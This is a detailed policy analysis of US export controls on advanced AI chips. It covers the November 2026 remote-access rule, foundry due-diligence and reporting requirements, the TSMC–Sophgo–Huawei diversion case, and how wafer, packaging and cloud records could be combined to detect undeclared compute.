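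The checks can also go out of date. A supplier has the most influence over a data centre just before a sale, when it can refuse to ship. Two years later the centre may have entirely different customers, and the operator is responsible for noticing if it has crossed the threshold. An operator that regularly buys new chips will have to answer the supplier's questions again, but one that has finished buying has much less reason to be open with the supplier.

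The January rule on H200s, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), has more requirements. BIS had generally presumed that it would refuse to license sales of the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China, but the rule introduced case-by-case review. The applicant has to show that the sale won't reduce supply to US customers, that an independent US laboratory has tested the product, and that the Chinese buyer has export-compliance procedures, including screening its own customers. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), applicants must also certify safeguards on remote access.

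These customer checks matter most if the Chinese buyer is a cloud provider. According to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the exporter must give BIS a list of the buyer's intended remote users who are in, or have an ultimate parent in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. The exporter must also verify the buyer's customer checks, physical security and limits on transferring model weights. If this summary is accurate, BIS could receive the names of companies renting H200s in Shanghai while a server maker kept the equivalent information about a data centre in Osaka.

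Neither rule creates a general system for reporting AI training. Under the November rule, a US developer could train a model on 200,000 chips in Texas without telling BIS. A British developer with no connection to a restricted country could do the same with 100,000 chips in Norway, although its name might appear in a supplier's records. WilmerHale describes the data-centre control as covering exports to foreign countries. A data centre in Virginia that buys its chips from an American seller would therefore seem to fall outside it, even if it rents them to a company from Beijing. The customer checks that Commerce proposed in January 2024 would have applied to that rental.

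The November rule is therefore quite well suited to enforcing export controls but nearly useless for early notice of a large training run. It requires someone to ask about ownership before chips leave the supplier, when export-control officials most need an answer. But under the rule, BIS receives no total for the computing power that any customer uses, and it learns a developer's name only if the rental needs a licence or qualifies for an exception.

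### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS used to tell companies that its rules did not cover renting out computing power. In advice that WilmerHale quotes, it reasoned that a cloud provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Cloud companies relied on this advice for years. WilmerHale considers the new rule a significant exception to that advice and questions whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most US export controls, authorizes every part of it.

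BIS's own conduct adds to the doubt. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the 2018 law to remote access through cloud services, apparently because it believed it needed the change. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule ten months later. BIS's announcement also described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. WilmerHale takes it as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

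In the rule, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". This is fairly convincing for the server maker in the Osaka example, which is shipping goods abroad. Export controls already restrict sales when the seller knows the buyer will use the goods for a prohibited purpose, and section 744.24 adds another such purpose.

The argument is weaker for an operator that bought its chips lawfully years ago and now accepts a Chinese customer. No chip crosses a border or changes owner, so BIS has to treat the new rental contract itself as a transfer. The old advice and the new rule are barely consistent, because the advice was about what the user receives and the rule is about what the owner does with its chips. But a company that had read the advice would have had little reason to expect a rental to count as a transfer. The same problem affects BIS's claim that the 2023 control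 always covered a customer renting more than half of a data centre.

If a court accepted this distinction, BIS could lose its power over chips already installed abroad but keep it over new sales. Operators that need new chips every year would still have to satisfy their suppliers, so the rule would still affect the fastest-growing data centres but have little effect on those that had stopped buying chips.

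The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the dispute by giving BIS explicit authority over remote access. The bill will lapse unless it is enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, about six weeks before the deadline for existing data centres to obtain their licences.

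## What a foundry can see in a chip order

A foundry's records of a chip order begin before it prints the first wafer, months before the chips exist and a cloud provider can report on them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments should track AI chips through the supply chain instead of searching for hidden data centres. Few companies make the chips, whereas a secret data centre may be hard to detect, and a developer could spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors would first establish where the chips are, for example by monitoring fabrication plants, and then keep track of them with cameras or devices on the chips. The inspectors' initial count depends on what the foundry knows about each order.

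### From design file to shipped wafers

Suppose a chip designer in Singapore wants a foundry to make an AI chip with a die of 814 mm², the same area as an H100's. The designer chooses a manufacturing process, or "node", and the foundry supplies the design rules for it. At this stage the foundry knows the designer's name, address and bank details, and it can ask who owns the company.

Once the design is complete, the designer sends the foundry a layout file with the shapes on every layer of the chip. The foundry uses the file to make masks, the stencils through which light prints the circuits onto a wafer. The file also gives the foundry the exact die area, which is a clue to what the chip is for. The printing machines can expose at most about 858 mm² at a time, and few products other than AI, graphics and large server chips come close to that limit.

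The layout also contains every transistor and the circuits that connect the die to its memory. A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs more than a thousand data connections, crowded along one edge of the die, so an experienced engineer could probably recognise these connections.

Contracts could, however, bar a foundry from analysing confidential material such as the design file, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Even with permission, it can be hard to judge a chip's performance from the file, for example because the designer can decide later how fast to run the chip. BIS therefore prefers facts that companies can verify: the node, which the foundry knows because it makes the chip, and the transistor count, which it can confirm with the packaging company.

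The packaging company matters because a finished chip can contain several dies. In 2023, BIS told foundries to treat a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a red flag. A designer could order dies with 40 billion transistors each and have another company package two of them together. The foundry would see a die below the threshold, but the finished chip would have 80 billion transistors, as many as an H100. BIS describes a similar workaround and adds that even a chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the performance limit.

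After testing trial wafers, the designer orders in volume, and the foundry learns how many wafers the designer wants and when. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains that US rules define a front-end fabricator by its work on the wafer, such as printing, etching and depositing layers. If another company does the packaging, the foundry ships the wafers to it and may hear nothing more about them.

| Fact | When the foundry learns it | How sure it can be |
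|---|---|---|
| Ordering company | Before production | Sure of the name, less sure of the owners |
| Process node | When the designer chooses it | Certain |
| Die area | When the layout arrives | Certain |
| Transistor count | When the layout arrives | Good for one die if the contract allows analysis; the finished chip's total may require the packaging company |
| Memory interface | When the layout arrives | Good, if the contract allows analysis |
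| Number of wafers | With each order | Certain |
| Packaging company | By the time wafers ship | Sure of the first destination only |
| Owner or renter of the finished chips | Normally never | Has only the customer's word |

In the earlier example of the Osaka data centre, the foundry's files would name the chip designer but not the server maker, the data centre or the customer with a parent in Beijing. So a foundry can't tell BIS whether a particular rental needs a licence, but it can report that a designer has ordered enough wafers for several very large clusters, long before any of the chips are on sale. Designers would want BIS to keep this confidential, because an order also reveals their product plans.

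### How many chips 10,000 wafers make

Suppose the Singapore designer orders 10,000 wafers. The foundry knows exactly how many dies fit on each one, because it arranges them itself. An outsider who knows only the die area can use a standard approximation:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge, where rectangles don't fit a circle. For a 300 mm wafer and an 814 mm² die, this gives

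86.8 − 23.4 ≈ 63 dies.

Some dies have defects. The yield is the share that work, and large dies tend to have a lower yield because each one is more likely to contain a flaw. At an assumed yield of 70%, the order produces

10,000 × 63 × 0.70 ≈ 440,000 chips.

That assumes one die per chip. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large dies in each package, so the same number of good dies would make only 220,000 Blackwell chips.

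Yield is the largest source of error. At a 50% yield the order would produce 315,000 chips, and at 90% it would produce 567,000. Yield also depends partly on a commercial decision, since a designer can switch off a faulty section of a die and sell the rest as a slower product. The foundry can estimate yield much better than an outsider because it monitors defects on its own production lines. But it may not see the final test results if another company does the testing.

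Some working dies reach the market late or not at all. Suppose the designer stores 20% of its working dies for later, the packaging company ruins 5% of the rest, and the designer keeps 3% of the finished chips as replacements for any that fail. Of the 441,000 working dies, about 325,000 would reach the market as new chips.

| Assumptions for 10,000 wafers | Chips on sale |
|---|---|
| 90% yield, no storage, packaging losses or spares | 567,000 |
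| 70% yield, no storage, packaging losses or spares | 441,000 |
| 70% yield, with storage, packaging losses and spares | 325,000 |
| 50% yield, with storage, packaging losses and spares | 232,000 |

The highest estimate is about 2.4 times the lowest. Stored dies can also distort the count in the other direction. If the designer packages last year's dies this spring, more chips will appear than this spring's wafers could have yielded.

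An estimate this rough can show that a designer has become a major AI chip producer, but it can't reveal a small diversion. Each percentage point of yield changes the total by 6,300 chips, more than eight times the 758 H100s that a data centre may rent to restricted-country companies before the November 2026 limit applies. At 70% yield, a foundry can make 758 H100s from about 17 wafers.

### Packaging and memory as checks

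The packaging company can make the estimate much narrower because it knows how many dies it packaged and how many chips passed the final test, so nobody has to guess the yield. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 also showed that an order for advanced packaging is a much stronger sign of an AI chip than a wafer order is.

Packaging records are less useful as an independent check on wafer counts if TSMC both makes the wafers and does the advanced packaging. Comparing the two counts would probably reveal a mistake in the wafer count, but a company that wanted to mislead a government could change both.

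The memory comes from other companies, whose records give a more independent count. An H100 uses five stacks of HBM, so 441,000 chips like it would need about 2.2 million stacks. Suppose the memory makers' records show that only 1.6 million stacks, enough for 320,000 chips, went to the designer's packaging company. An official would then have reason to ask whether the other 121,000 dies are faulty, in storage or with a packaging company that the designer hasn't mentioned.

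The check fails if the designer has memory left over from an earlier order, or if the official has the wrong number of stacks per chip. It also doesn't work for AI chips that don't use HBM. A memory maker may know only the name of a distributor. Still, someone who hides a large production run of leading AI chips has to hide the memory too, and the memory makers have no obvious reason to help hide it.

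### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

Since 2020, the United States has barred Huawei from using TSMC's advanced manufacturing without a licence. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made wafers for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* describes Sophgo as an ally of Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines. Sophgo ordered about $500 million worth of wafers as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei, according to an August letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026).

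In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and notified the US and Taiwanese governments. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020, and Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China chips at 7 nanometres or below that customers could use for AI, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2025). The US government also put Sophgo on its export blacklist. In January 2025, it responded to the case with a rule that makes foundries scrutinise such orders, Alper reported for Reuters.

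Analysts estimate that TSMC made nearly three million dies matching the design, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe over Chips* (2025). Some of these dies may have been faulty or never reached Huawei. The number of finished processors also depends on how many dies each model uses. Huawei's 910C uses two, so three million working dies could make at most 1.5 million 910Cs.

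The estimates of dies and money are reasonably consistent. Assuming a 7-nanometre wafer cost $10,000, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, and three million good dies would mean 60 from each. At a 70% yield, each wafer would have had room for about 86 dies, which by the earlier formula implies a die of roughly 630 mm², a believable size for a large AI chip. The two figures may not be independent, though, because the committee takes the $500 million from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which it also cites for its statement that Huawei obtained "millions" of dies.

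In April 2025, two unnamed people told Reuters that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. That fits the legal maximum, which would be $1 billion for $500 million of wafers. Cao (2025) noted in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* that it was unclear how or when the case would end. To seek a penalty, the Commerce Department would typically send TSMC a proposed charging letter listing the violations and showing how it calculated the fine, and TSMC would have 30 days to respond. Tom's Hardware reported that the department had not yet taken official action.

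There has been no sign of a settlement since. A December 2025 press release from the House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar* (2025), quoted its chairman, John Moolenaar, praising the department for "holding TSMC accountable", but didn't mention a fine. In February 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) called that penalty the agency's second-highest ever. The highest was the $300 million that Seagate, a maker of hard disk drives, paid in 2023, so TSMC can't have paid more than $252 million by then. Moolenaar's August 2026 letter still called the $1 billion penalty "potential".

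A settlement could be much smaller. Seagate sent Huawei more than $1.1 billion worth of drives and paid $300 million, or about 27% of their value. The same percentage of $500 million would be around $136 million. Applied Materials, however, paid the maximum.

### Which facts could have raised the alarm

An order placed under Sophgo's name did not have to mention Huawei, and the chip may have had too few transistors to trigger the main technical warning sign, BIS's red flag of 50 billion. Nvidia's A100, also a 7-nanometre chip, has about 54 billion transistors on 826 mm². At the same density, a 630 mm² die would have around 41 billion. The die area is also a rough estimate, but the calculation shows how a foundry could follow the transistor guideline and still make a powerful AI chip.

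The size of the orders was probably a better clue. A company selling nearly three million large AI processors would have been among the world's biggest AI chip designers, and TSMC could have asked Sophgo who was buying them. Suspicion would have grown only gradually, since a first order for a few hundred wafers might have looked like an order for any new product. But if TSMC had stopped after 5,000 of the estimated 50,000 wafers, it would have prevented about 90% of the production.

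Packaging was another clue. The committee's letter says the dies exported to Sophgo were unpackaged. A large die with HBM connections needs advanced packaging, so TSMC could have asked who would package them and where the memory would come from. Moolenaar wrote in December 2025 that the evidence suggested Huawei's flagship chip was made in Taiwan and South Korea. South Korea presumably supplied the memory, in which case a memory maker may have had records of the same production under a different customer's name.

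TSMC may also have been able to compare the chip's layout with that of Huawei's original Ascend 910, which it made before the 2020 ban. This might have shown similarities, though its contracts with the two customers could have prohibited the comparison. TechInsights didn't need either customer's permission to take apart a finished processor, but by the time it did, TSMC had already made the dies.

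An analyst told Reuters that the risk of the technology reaching a company like Huawei was too high, which could make TSMC liable, according to Tweakers. That judgment is easier to make with hindsight, because other Chinese companies were also designing large chips in 2023, and TSMC could lawfully make those that stayed within the performance limits for customers that weren't on a blacklist. Still, a foundry that saw a large die, unusual volume and an unexplained packaging arrangement in one customer's orders had enough reason to investigate before making millions of dies. The House Select Committee on China says TSMC has since cut ties with other companies over similar concerns.

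TSMC now asks many of these questions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways a foundry can show that an advanced chip is not controlled. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* reports that TSMC then told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has a US licence. Chinese designers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips that don't use HBM or advanced packaging.

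TSMC's guidance also calls for closer checks on a customer's parent company, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries abroad. The account comes from two unnamed people, and TSMC confirmed only that it would comply with the new rules. If the account is right, the checks on packaging and shipping would have been particularly relevant to Sophgo, but a front company could still lie about its buyers.

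### Foundries in China

Foundry records cover a much smaller share of the chips China makes for itself. SMIC and other Chinese foundries don't report their orders to the US or Taiwanese governments. The United States claims authority over some chips made abroad with American technology, but a Chinese foundry that makes processors for Huawei has little reason to send BIS its customer list.

Cutting Huawei off from TSMC could therefore make its chip production harder to monitor as well as harder to carry out. Moolenaar argued in December 2025 that Huawei would have to rely on domestic production of the 910C and that it was "far from clear" whether China could do this at scale. If it can, US officials will have to estimate output from teardowns, memory purchases and sales of chipmaking equipment, all of which are less direct evidence of wafer counts than a foundry's order book.

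This is also a problem for Scher and Thiergart's proposal to track chips from the factory. They expect verification to need some participation from the countries being monitored, which for AI chips would have to include access to Chinese foundries.

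## The US reporting rules for foundries

Until 2025, a foundry that doubted a customer's description of a chip had little official guidance beyond a red flag for chips with 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In January 2025, about three months after a TSMC die was found in a Huawei processor, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules. Foundries must now assume that any advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless a trusted company vouches that it isn't.

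The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. It also applies to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, because US export rules cover advanced chips made abroad with American technology. BIS tightened it in November 2026.

### Which chips the presumption covers

Foundries and packaging companies must presume that certain chips they want to ship are data-centre chips under entry 3A090.a of the US control list. The presumption covers logic chips, which process data rather than store it, made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below. It also covers logic chips with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat. Most recent phone and laptop processors fit this description, as do all leading AI chips.

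A chip belongs in that entry if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800. It also belongs there if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92, where

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's advanced logic dies in mm².

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830 and a die area of 814 mm², so its density is about 19.4 and it meets both tests. The density test covers small, fast chips that a buyer could use in large numbers. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 falls under the entry if its die area is 300 mm², which gives a density of 6.7, but under a less strict entry if its die area is 400 mm², which gives a density of 5.0.

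Without the assumption that the chip is for data centres, a designer could keep a chip with a TPP below 4,800 out of the entry by describing it as a games processor.

Only foundries and packaging companies have to make these assumptions. A server maker that buys finished chips can classify them by their actual performance. In practice, the presumption mostly affects a foundry's shipments to a chip designer or a packaging company.

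### Who can vouch for a chip

The rule gives three ways to overcome the presumption.

| Who vouches for the chip | What the company must state |
|---|---|
| An approved or authorised designer | The chip's TPP and performance density, showing that it falls outside entry 3A090.a |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and the countries under US arms embargo | The finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, or has no HBM and is below a higher limit |
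| A packaging company on BIS's approved list | The same as for the foundry |

For chips without HBM, the higher limit is 35 billion transistors for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The January 2025 text gives no figure for 2028, so a literal reading would return the limit to 30 billion for that year, which BIS is very unlikely to have intended.

BIS's first list of approved packaging companies had 24 names, including ASE, Amkor, Samsung and TSMC. A foundry cannot rely on a statement from the buyer, or from a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. If no approved or authorised company can vouch for the chip, the foundry must follow all the licensing rules for AI chips, even if the chip is meant for a television.

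The foundry estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the most transistors its process can fit into each square millimetre. If the process can fit 90 million, a 300 mm² die counts as 27 billion transistors, and the foundry needs to do nothing more.

A 400 mm² die counts as having 36 billion transistors, which is over the basic limit, but real designs are rarely packed so tightly. At the density of Nvidia's A100, about 65 million transistors per square millimetre, the same die would have only 26 billion. The foundry may therefore use design software to estimate the number from the customer's layout file.

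The limit applies to the combined total for all advanced logic dies in the package. Two 200 mm² dies count the same as one 400 mm² die, so splitting a large chip in two no longer keeps it under the limit.

This procedure would probably have stopped the Sophgo orders. The die had perhaps 41 billion transistors, well above the new limit. Because Sophgo is Chinese, it could not have vouched for the chip. TSMC would have needed a licence unless a packaging company had made a false statement.

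### Approved and authorised designers

An approved designer has passed a check by the US government. BIS's first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Boeing and the payments company Block. An applicant describes its ownership, its links with governments and militaries, and the advanced chips it plans to make. It also agrees to let US officials inspect its premises. A committee of several US agencies then considers its record on export controls and its ability to prevent diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country cannot apply.

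A designer qualifies as authorised, without a prior check, if its headquarters are in Taiwan or in a country in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which are mostly US allies and members of international export-control agreements. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent may be located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and the designer must agree to supply information that the foundry passes to BIS.

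BIS reasoned that these countries also want to prevent diversion, and that companies based there are less likely to lie about their chips. That is a reasonable guess about the average company, but it offers little protection against a front company, which can open an office in Tokyo and name a local owner.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant authorised status to be temporary. Under the original rule, a designer that wanted to keep it after 13 April 2026 had to apply for approval, and would lose authorised status 180 days after applying. Shortly before that deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. A designer that applies on that day can remain authorised until 29 June 2027 while it waits for an answer.

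The extension created a problem for designers that applied early. If a company applied on 1 June 2026, its 180 days ran out on 28 November. Read literally, the rule would end the company's authorised status on 31 December if BIS had not yet approved it, while a competitor that applied on the last day would keep its status for another six months. BIS's summary of the extension suggests a more lenient reading, in which the 180 days start after 31 December. In the summary, BIS also tells companies to apply by that date, but the rule itself appears to let a start-up founded in 2027 apply later.

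The 180-day period may also be too short for a new designer. Making and packaging a first batch of advanced chips can take several months, so a designer that applies before its design is ready could lose authorised status before the foundry ships anything.

### The vetting form and the quarterly report

For each authorised designer, the foundry completes a form with 21 yes-or-no questions. A "yes" is a red flag, and the foundry has to explain how it resolved the problem before it can proceed.

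| Subject | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|
| Whether the designer is genuine | No website; website hosted in a different region from the company's address; telephone country code that doesn't match the address; email address without the company's domain name; invalid address; supposedly civilian company at a military site; corporate records that contradict its claims |
| US lists of restricted parties | Matching company name; matching address; senior managers or technical leaders in common with a listed company |
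| Related companies | Parent, subsidiary or ultimate owner based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country; parent, subsidiary or ultimate owner on a restricted list; another party to the deal based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country |
| The order | Stated use that doesn't fit the business; quantity that doesn't fit the company's size; freight company as the final destination; several freight companies in third countries; refusal to answer questions about users or uses; other companies' names on the invoices; payment above the market price; payment from an uninvolved company in a third country |

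A competent front company could pass many of these checks by buying a domain name and renting an office. It would have more trouble with the questions about its technical leaders and the size of its order. Few engineers can design a large AI chip, and investigators can trace their careers. A company with 20 employees would also struggle to explain an order for 10,000 wafers.

Each quarter, the foundry emails BIS a report under section 743.9 of the export regulations. It contains:

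- the foundry's name and address
- the authorised designer's name, address and contact person
- the completed vetting form
- the designer and product name of each controlled chip, with the model number if known
- the quantity of each chip sold to the designer during the quarter.

The first report was due on 31 May 2025 and covered sales from mid-January to the end of April. The reporting periods now end on the last day of January, April, July and October, and the foundry has 30 days after each to report.

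These reports cover only a small part of AI chip production, because foundries don't have to report sales to approved designers. The four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, are all approved. BIS can use the reports to look for suspicious newcomers, but not to estimate global AI chip production.

The wording also leaves unclear whether foundries must report slower chips. Foundries must report making chips for an authorised designer if the chips are controlled "or presumed to be" controlled. A phone processor is initially presumed to be an AI chip, so the foundry may have to report it even after the designer's datasheet shows that it is harmless. But the quantity field mentions only chips that actually belong in the entry, so one foundry could report hundreds of phone chips while another reports none.

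The report omits several facts that a foundry knows, including the number of wafers, the die area and the packaging company. The rule also does not specify how to count chips when the foundry sells untested wafers, which contain an unknown number of working dies.

The reports may also arrive too late to stop a shipment. A wafer sold on 1 February appears in a report due on 30 May, almost 17 weeks later. By then the finished chips could have been on sale for more than a month.

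BIS expected the rule to produce 1,704 submissions, including reports and requests for approval, and estimated they would take 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each. That might be enough time to update a form for a familiar customer, but checking a new designer's owners and senior engineers would take much longer.

### What changed in November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it wants more oversight of companies from certain countries that have their advanced chips made elsewhere. The rule, best known for its limits on data centres, made two large changes for foundries.

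BIS first barred foundries and packaging companies from overcoming the presumption with their own statements about transistors if the chip's designer is located in an affected country or has an ultimate parent headquartered in one. According to the National Law Review (2026), these countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, plus those in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China, Russia and several Middle Eastern states. Such a designer generally needs approved or authorised status, however small its chip.

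A Chinese designer can't get either status. Before November, it could order a phone processor with 20 billion transistors if an approved company packaged it. Now a foundry apparently needs a licence to make any logic chip at 16 nanometres or below for a Chinese designer. That would explain why TSMC reportedly told staff to halt such orders.

The other change is a worldwide licence requirement. If a chip falls under entry 3A090.a and its designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry or packaging company needs a licence to ship it anywhere, even to a packaging plant in the same city.

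In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule introduced a similar requirement: a licence to send AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended partly on the designer's status. But companies did not have to comply fully until 15 May 2025, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier notes, and BIS gave up enforcing the rule that month. From May 2025 until November 2026, a foundry could probably make an AI chip for an unapproved designer in a friendly country without a licence, unless the shipment needed one for another reason.

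Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers of advanced chips. Israel is not in Group A:1 or A:5, so a company based there can't be authorised. It needs a licence for each controlled chip unless BIS has already approved the company. An Israeli company with an excellent record is therefore in a worse position than an unknown one in Japan, which can qualify as authorised just by agreeing to the reports. The difference would be easier to defend if BIS had given Israeli designers time to apply before the new requirement took effect.

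BIS's refusal to approve a designer also has more serious consequences now. In the January 2025 rule, BIS assured applicants that a refusal would not create any new licence requirement. That is still technically true, but an AI chip designer outside the favoured countries already needs licences until BIS approves it, so a refusal leaves that requirement in place.

### A Singapore start-up and its two chips

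Suppose the Singapore designer from the earlier wafer example is a start-up with two products. Its AI chip has 80 billion transistors and HBM. Its video chip, for security cameras, has 20 billion transistors, no HBM and a TPP far below the limits. TSMC makes both at 7 nanometres in Taiwan, ASE packages them there, and the start-up ships them to Singapore.

| Period | AI chip | Video chip |
|---|---|---|
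| 2024 | Red flag, so TSMC must investigate | TSMC can usually rely on the start-up's description |
| June 2025 to 18 November 2026 | Controlled, but probably no licence for these shipments | ASE states that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors; no licence |
| Since 19 November 2026 | Licence to send wafers to ASE, and a licence to send chips to Singapore | ASE's statement no longer helps; TSMC needs a licence until the start-up has approval |

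The start-up can't become authorised because Singapore, like Israel, is outside the qualifying groups. Between 2025 and 2026, BIS would not have received a quarterly report on either chip, because those reports covered only authorised designers. Now the start-up can't get its wafers until BIS has received a licence application or a request for approval. This gives the agency more information about the AI chip, but it also requires paperwork for a camera chip that poses no obvious risk.

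If the start-up moved its design business to a subsidiary with real headquarters in Tokyo, the subsidiary could apparently qualify as an authorised designer, and TSMC would begin sending quarterly reports to BIS. The January 2025 criteria exclude designers with a parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, but not those with a parent in Singapore. A subsidiary that existed only on paper should fail the vetting questions, although that depends on how carefully TSMC checks.

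### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) responded to the January rule with seven requests. Its members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, so it represents many of the companies that would bear the costs.

The most practical objection was about timing. If a designer has no special status, the foundry needs the packaging company's statement before it can ship the wafers. But the packaging company can't examine a finished chip until it has received and packaged the wafers, so its statement can only describe what it plans to make, based partly on details from the foundry. The association wanted BIS to stop requiring the statement for wafers going to an approved packaging company. That would solve the problem, but the government would lose a written commitment that it could use against a packaging company that built something else.

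The association also asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that nobody was likely to train AI on them. It offered to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent, such as connections between dies, because a designer could connect several small dies. This limited exemption seems reasonable because it would spare many ordinary chips without letting designers avoid the rules by combining small dies.

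Several customers often share one "multi-project" wafer to reduce the cost of testing prototypes, and each receives perhaps a few hundred dies. The association also asked BIS to exempt these wafers or accept the foundry's own statement that a chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. As a fallback, it suggested a limit of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer in each production run. At a yield of 70%, 600 dies would make 420 working chips, which would be of little use for training a leading model. But a customer could join several runs, so BIS would also need an annual limit.

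The other requests were narrower:

- Exempt test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process and gets back after packaging.
- Leave "dummy" transistors out of the count. They do no calculations and only help keep the surface of the wafer even during manufacturing.
- Extend a company's approved status to its subsidiaries.
- Limit approved status to companies that package chips, because a company that only tests them can't confirm the number of transistors.

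The existing text seems to contradict the association's position on dummy transistors, since it requires foundries to count both "active and passive" ones. The request about subsidiaries has mattered more since November 2026. An Israeli design office owned by an approved American company needs to know whether it shares its parent's status.

There is little sign that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) met these requests. Its April 2026 rule changed only the date for authorised designers. The extra eight months helped designers that had not yet applied, but this was not among the Semiconductor Industry Association's seven requests. In November, BIS said its changes to the presumption reduced the ways to overcome it, and its summary did not mention exemptions for small chips or prototypes.

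### Compliance, and Taiwan's own controls

The evidence that companies follow the rule is indirect. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it extended the deadline in April 2026 because it needed more time to process applications for approval, so designers were evidently applying. It expected the extension to bring 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. The reported halt to orders at TSMC also suggests that the largest foundry takes the November changes seriously. The possible $1 billion penalty against TSMC is weak evidence about enforcement of the reporting rules, because it concerns wafers that predate them.

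The Semiconductor Industry Association also urged Washington to coordinate its controls with other countries that make chips. Taiwan matters most because its government has direct legal authority over TSMC. In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export-control list, so Taiwanese companies need a government permit to supply them with sensitive technology. The US ban on Huawei already applied to TSMC, so the listing probably changed little for TSMC's chip orders at first. But it gives Taiwan its own grounds to block a sale if Washington relaxes its rules.

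But a list of names would not by itself have stopped the Sophgo orders, because the customer on TSMC's books was not Huawei.

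## Combining foundry, sales and cloud records

TSMC knew how many wafers it had made for Sophgo, but not that Huawei was getting the dies. A cloud provider knows who rents its own chips but may have no record of another 50,000 running in someone else's data center. To find out whether anyone has a large undeclared cluster, a government needs records from both foundries and cloud providers, and the sales and shipping records that connect them.

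In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) split verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to account for the use of every data centre they know about, and check that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. Cloud records help with the first task. For the second, officials can compare the number of chips factories have made with the number owners have declared.

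### A balance sheet for chips

The comparison works like a stock-take:

chips made = chips in declared data centres + chips in transit or stock + retired chips + unexplained chips

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) uses similar categories for an imagined treaty. The treaty would allow chips good enough for data centres to be only in a production plant, data centre, storage facility or destruction plant, or in transit between them for a limited time. Governments would report each chip's location, specification and unique identifier to an international organisation. Inspectors would try to confirm that "not many" chips were anywhere else, which is a realistic aim because counts of millions of items rarely match exactly.

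Suppose a designer's only product is a chip as fast as an H100, and officials collect these invented figures.

| Item | Chips | Who has the records |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 2,000,000 | Foundry, packaging company |
| In declared data centres | 1,700,000 | Cloud providers and other data-centre owners |
| In transit or stock | 200,000 | Chip designer, server makers, distributors |
| Retired | 20,000 | Data-centre owners |
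| Unexplained | 80,000 | Nobody; this is the remainder |

At 40% utilisation, the 80,000 unaccounted-for chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 37 days. But a production count of 2 million that is uncertain by 5% could be off by 100,000 chips, which is more than the gap itself. If the factories made 1.9 million, the other records account for more chips than exist, and if they made 2.1 million, 180,000 are missing. The same records could therefore be consistent with either honest reporting or a hidden stock large enough for several very large training runs.

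| Cluster | Why its size matters | Clusters that would fit within an error of 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | Limit on rentals to restricted-country companies in the November 2026 rule | About 130 |
| 5,000 H100s | Small enough for a government to hide | 20 |
| 32,500 H100s | Enough for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 3 |

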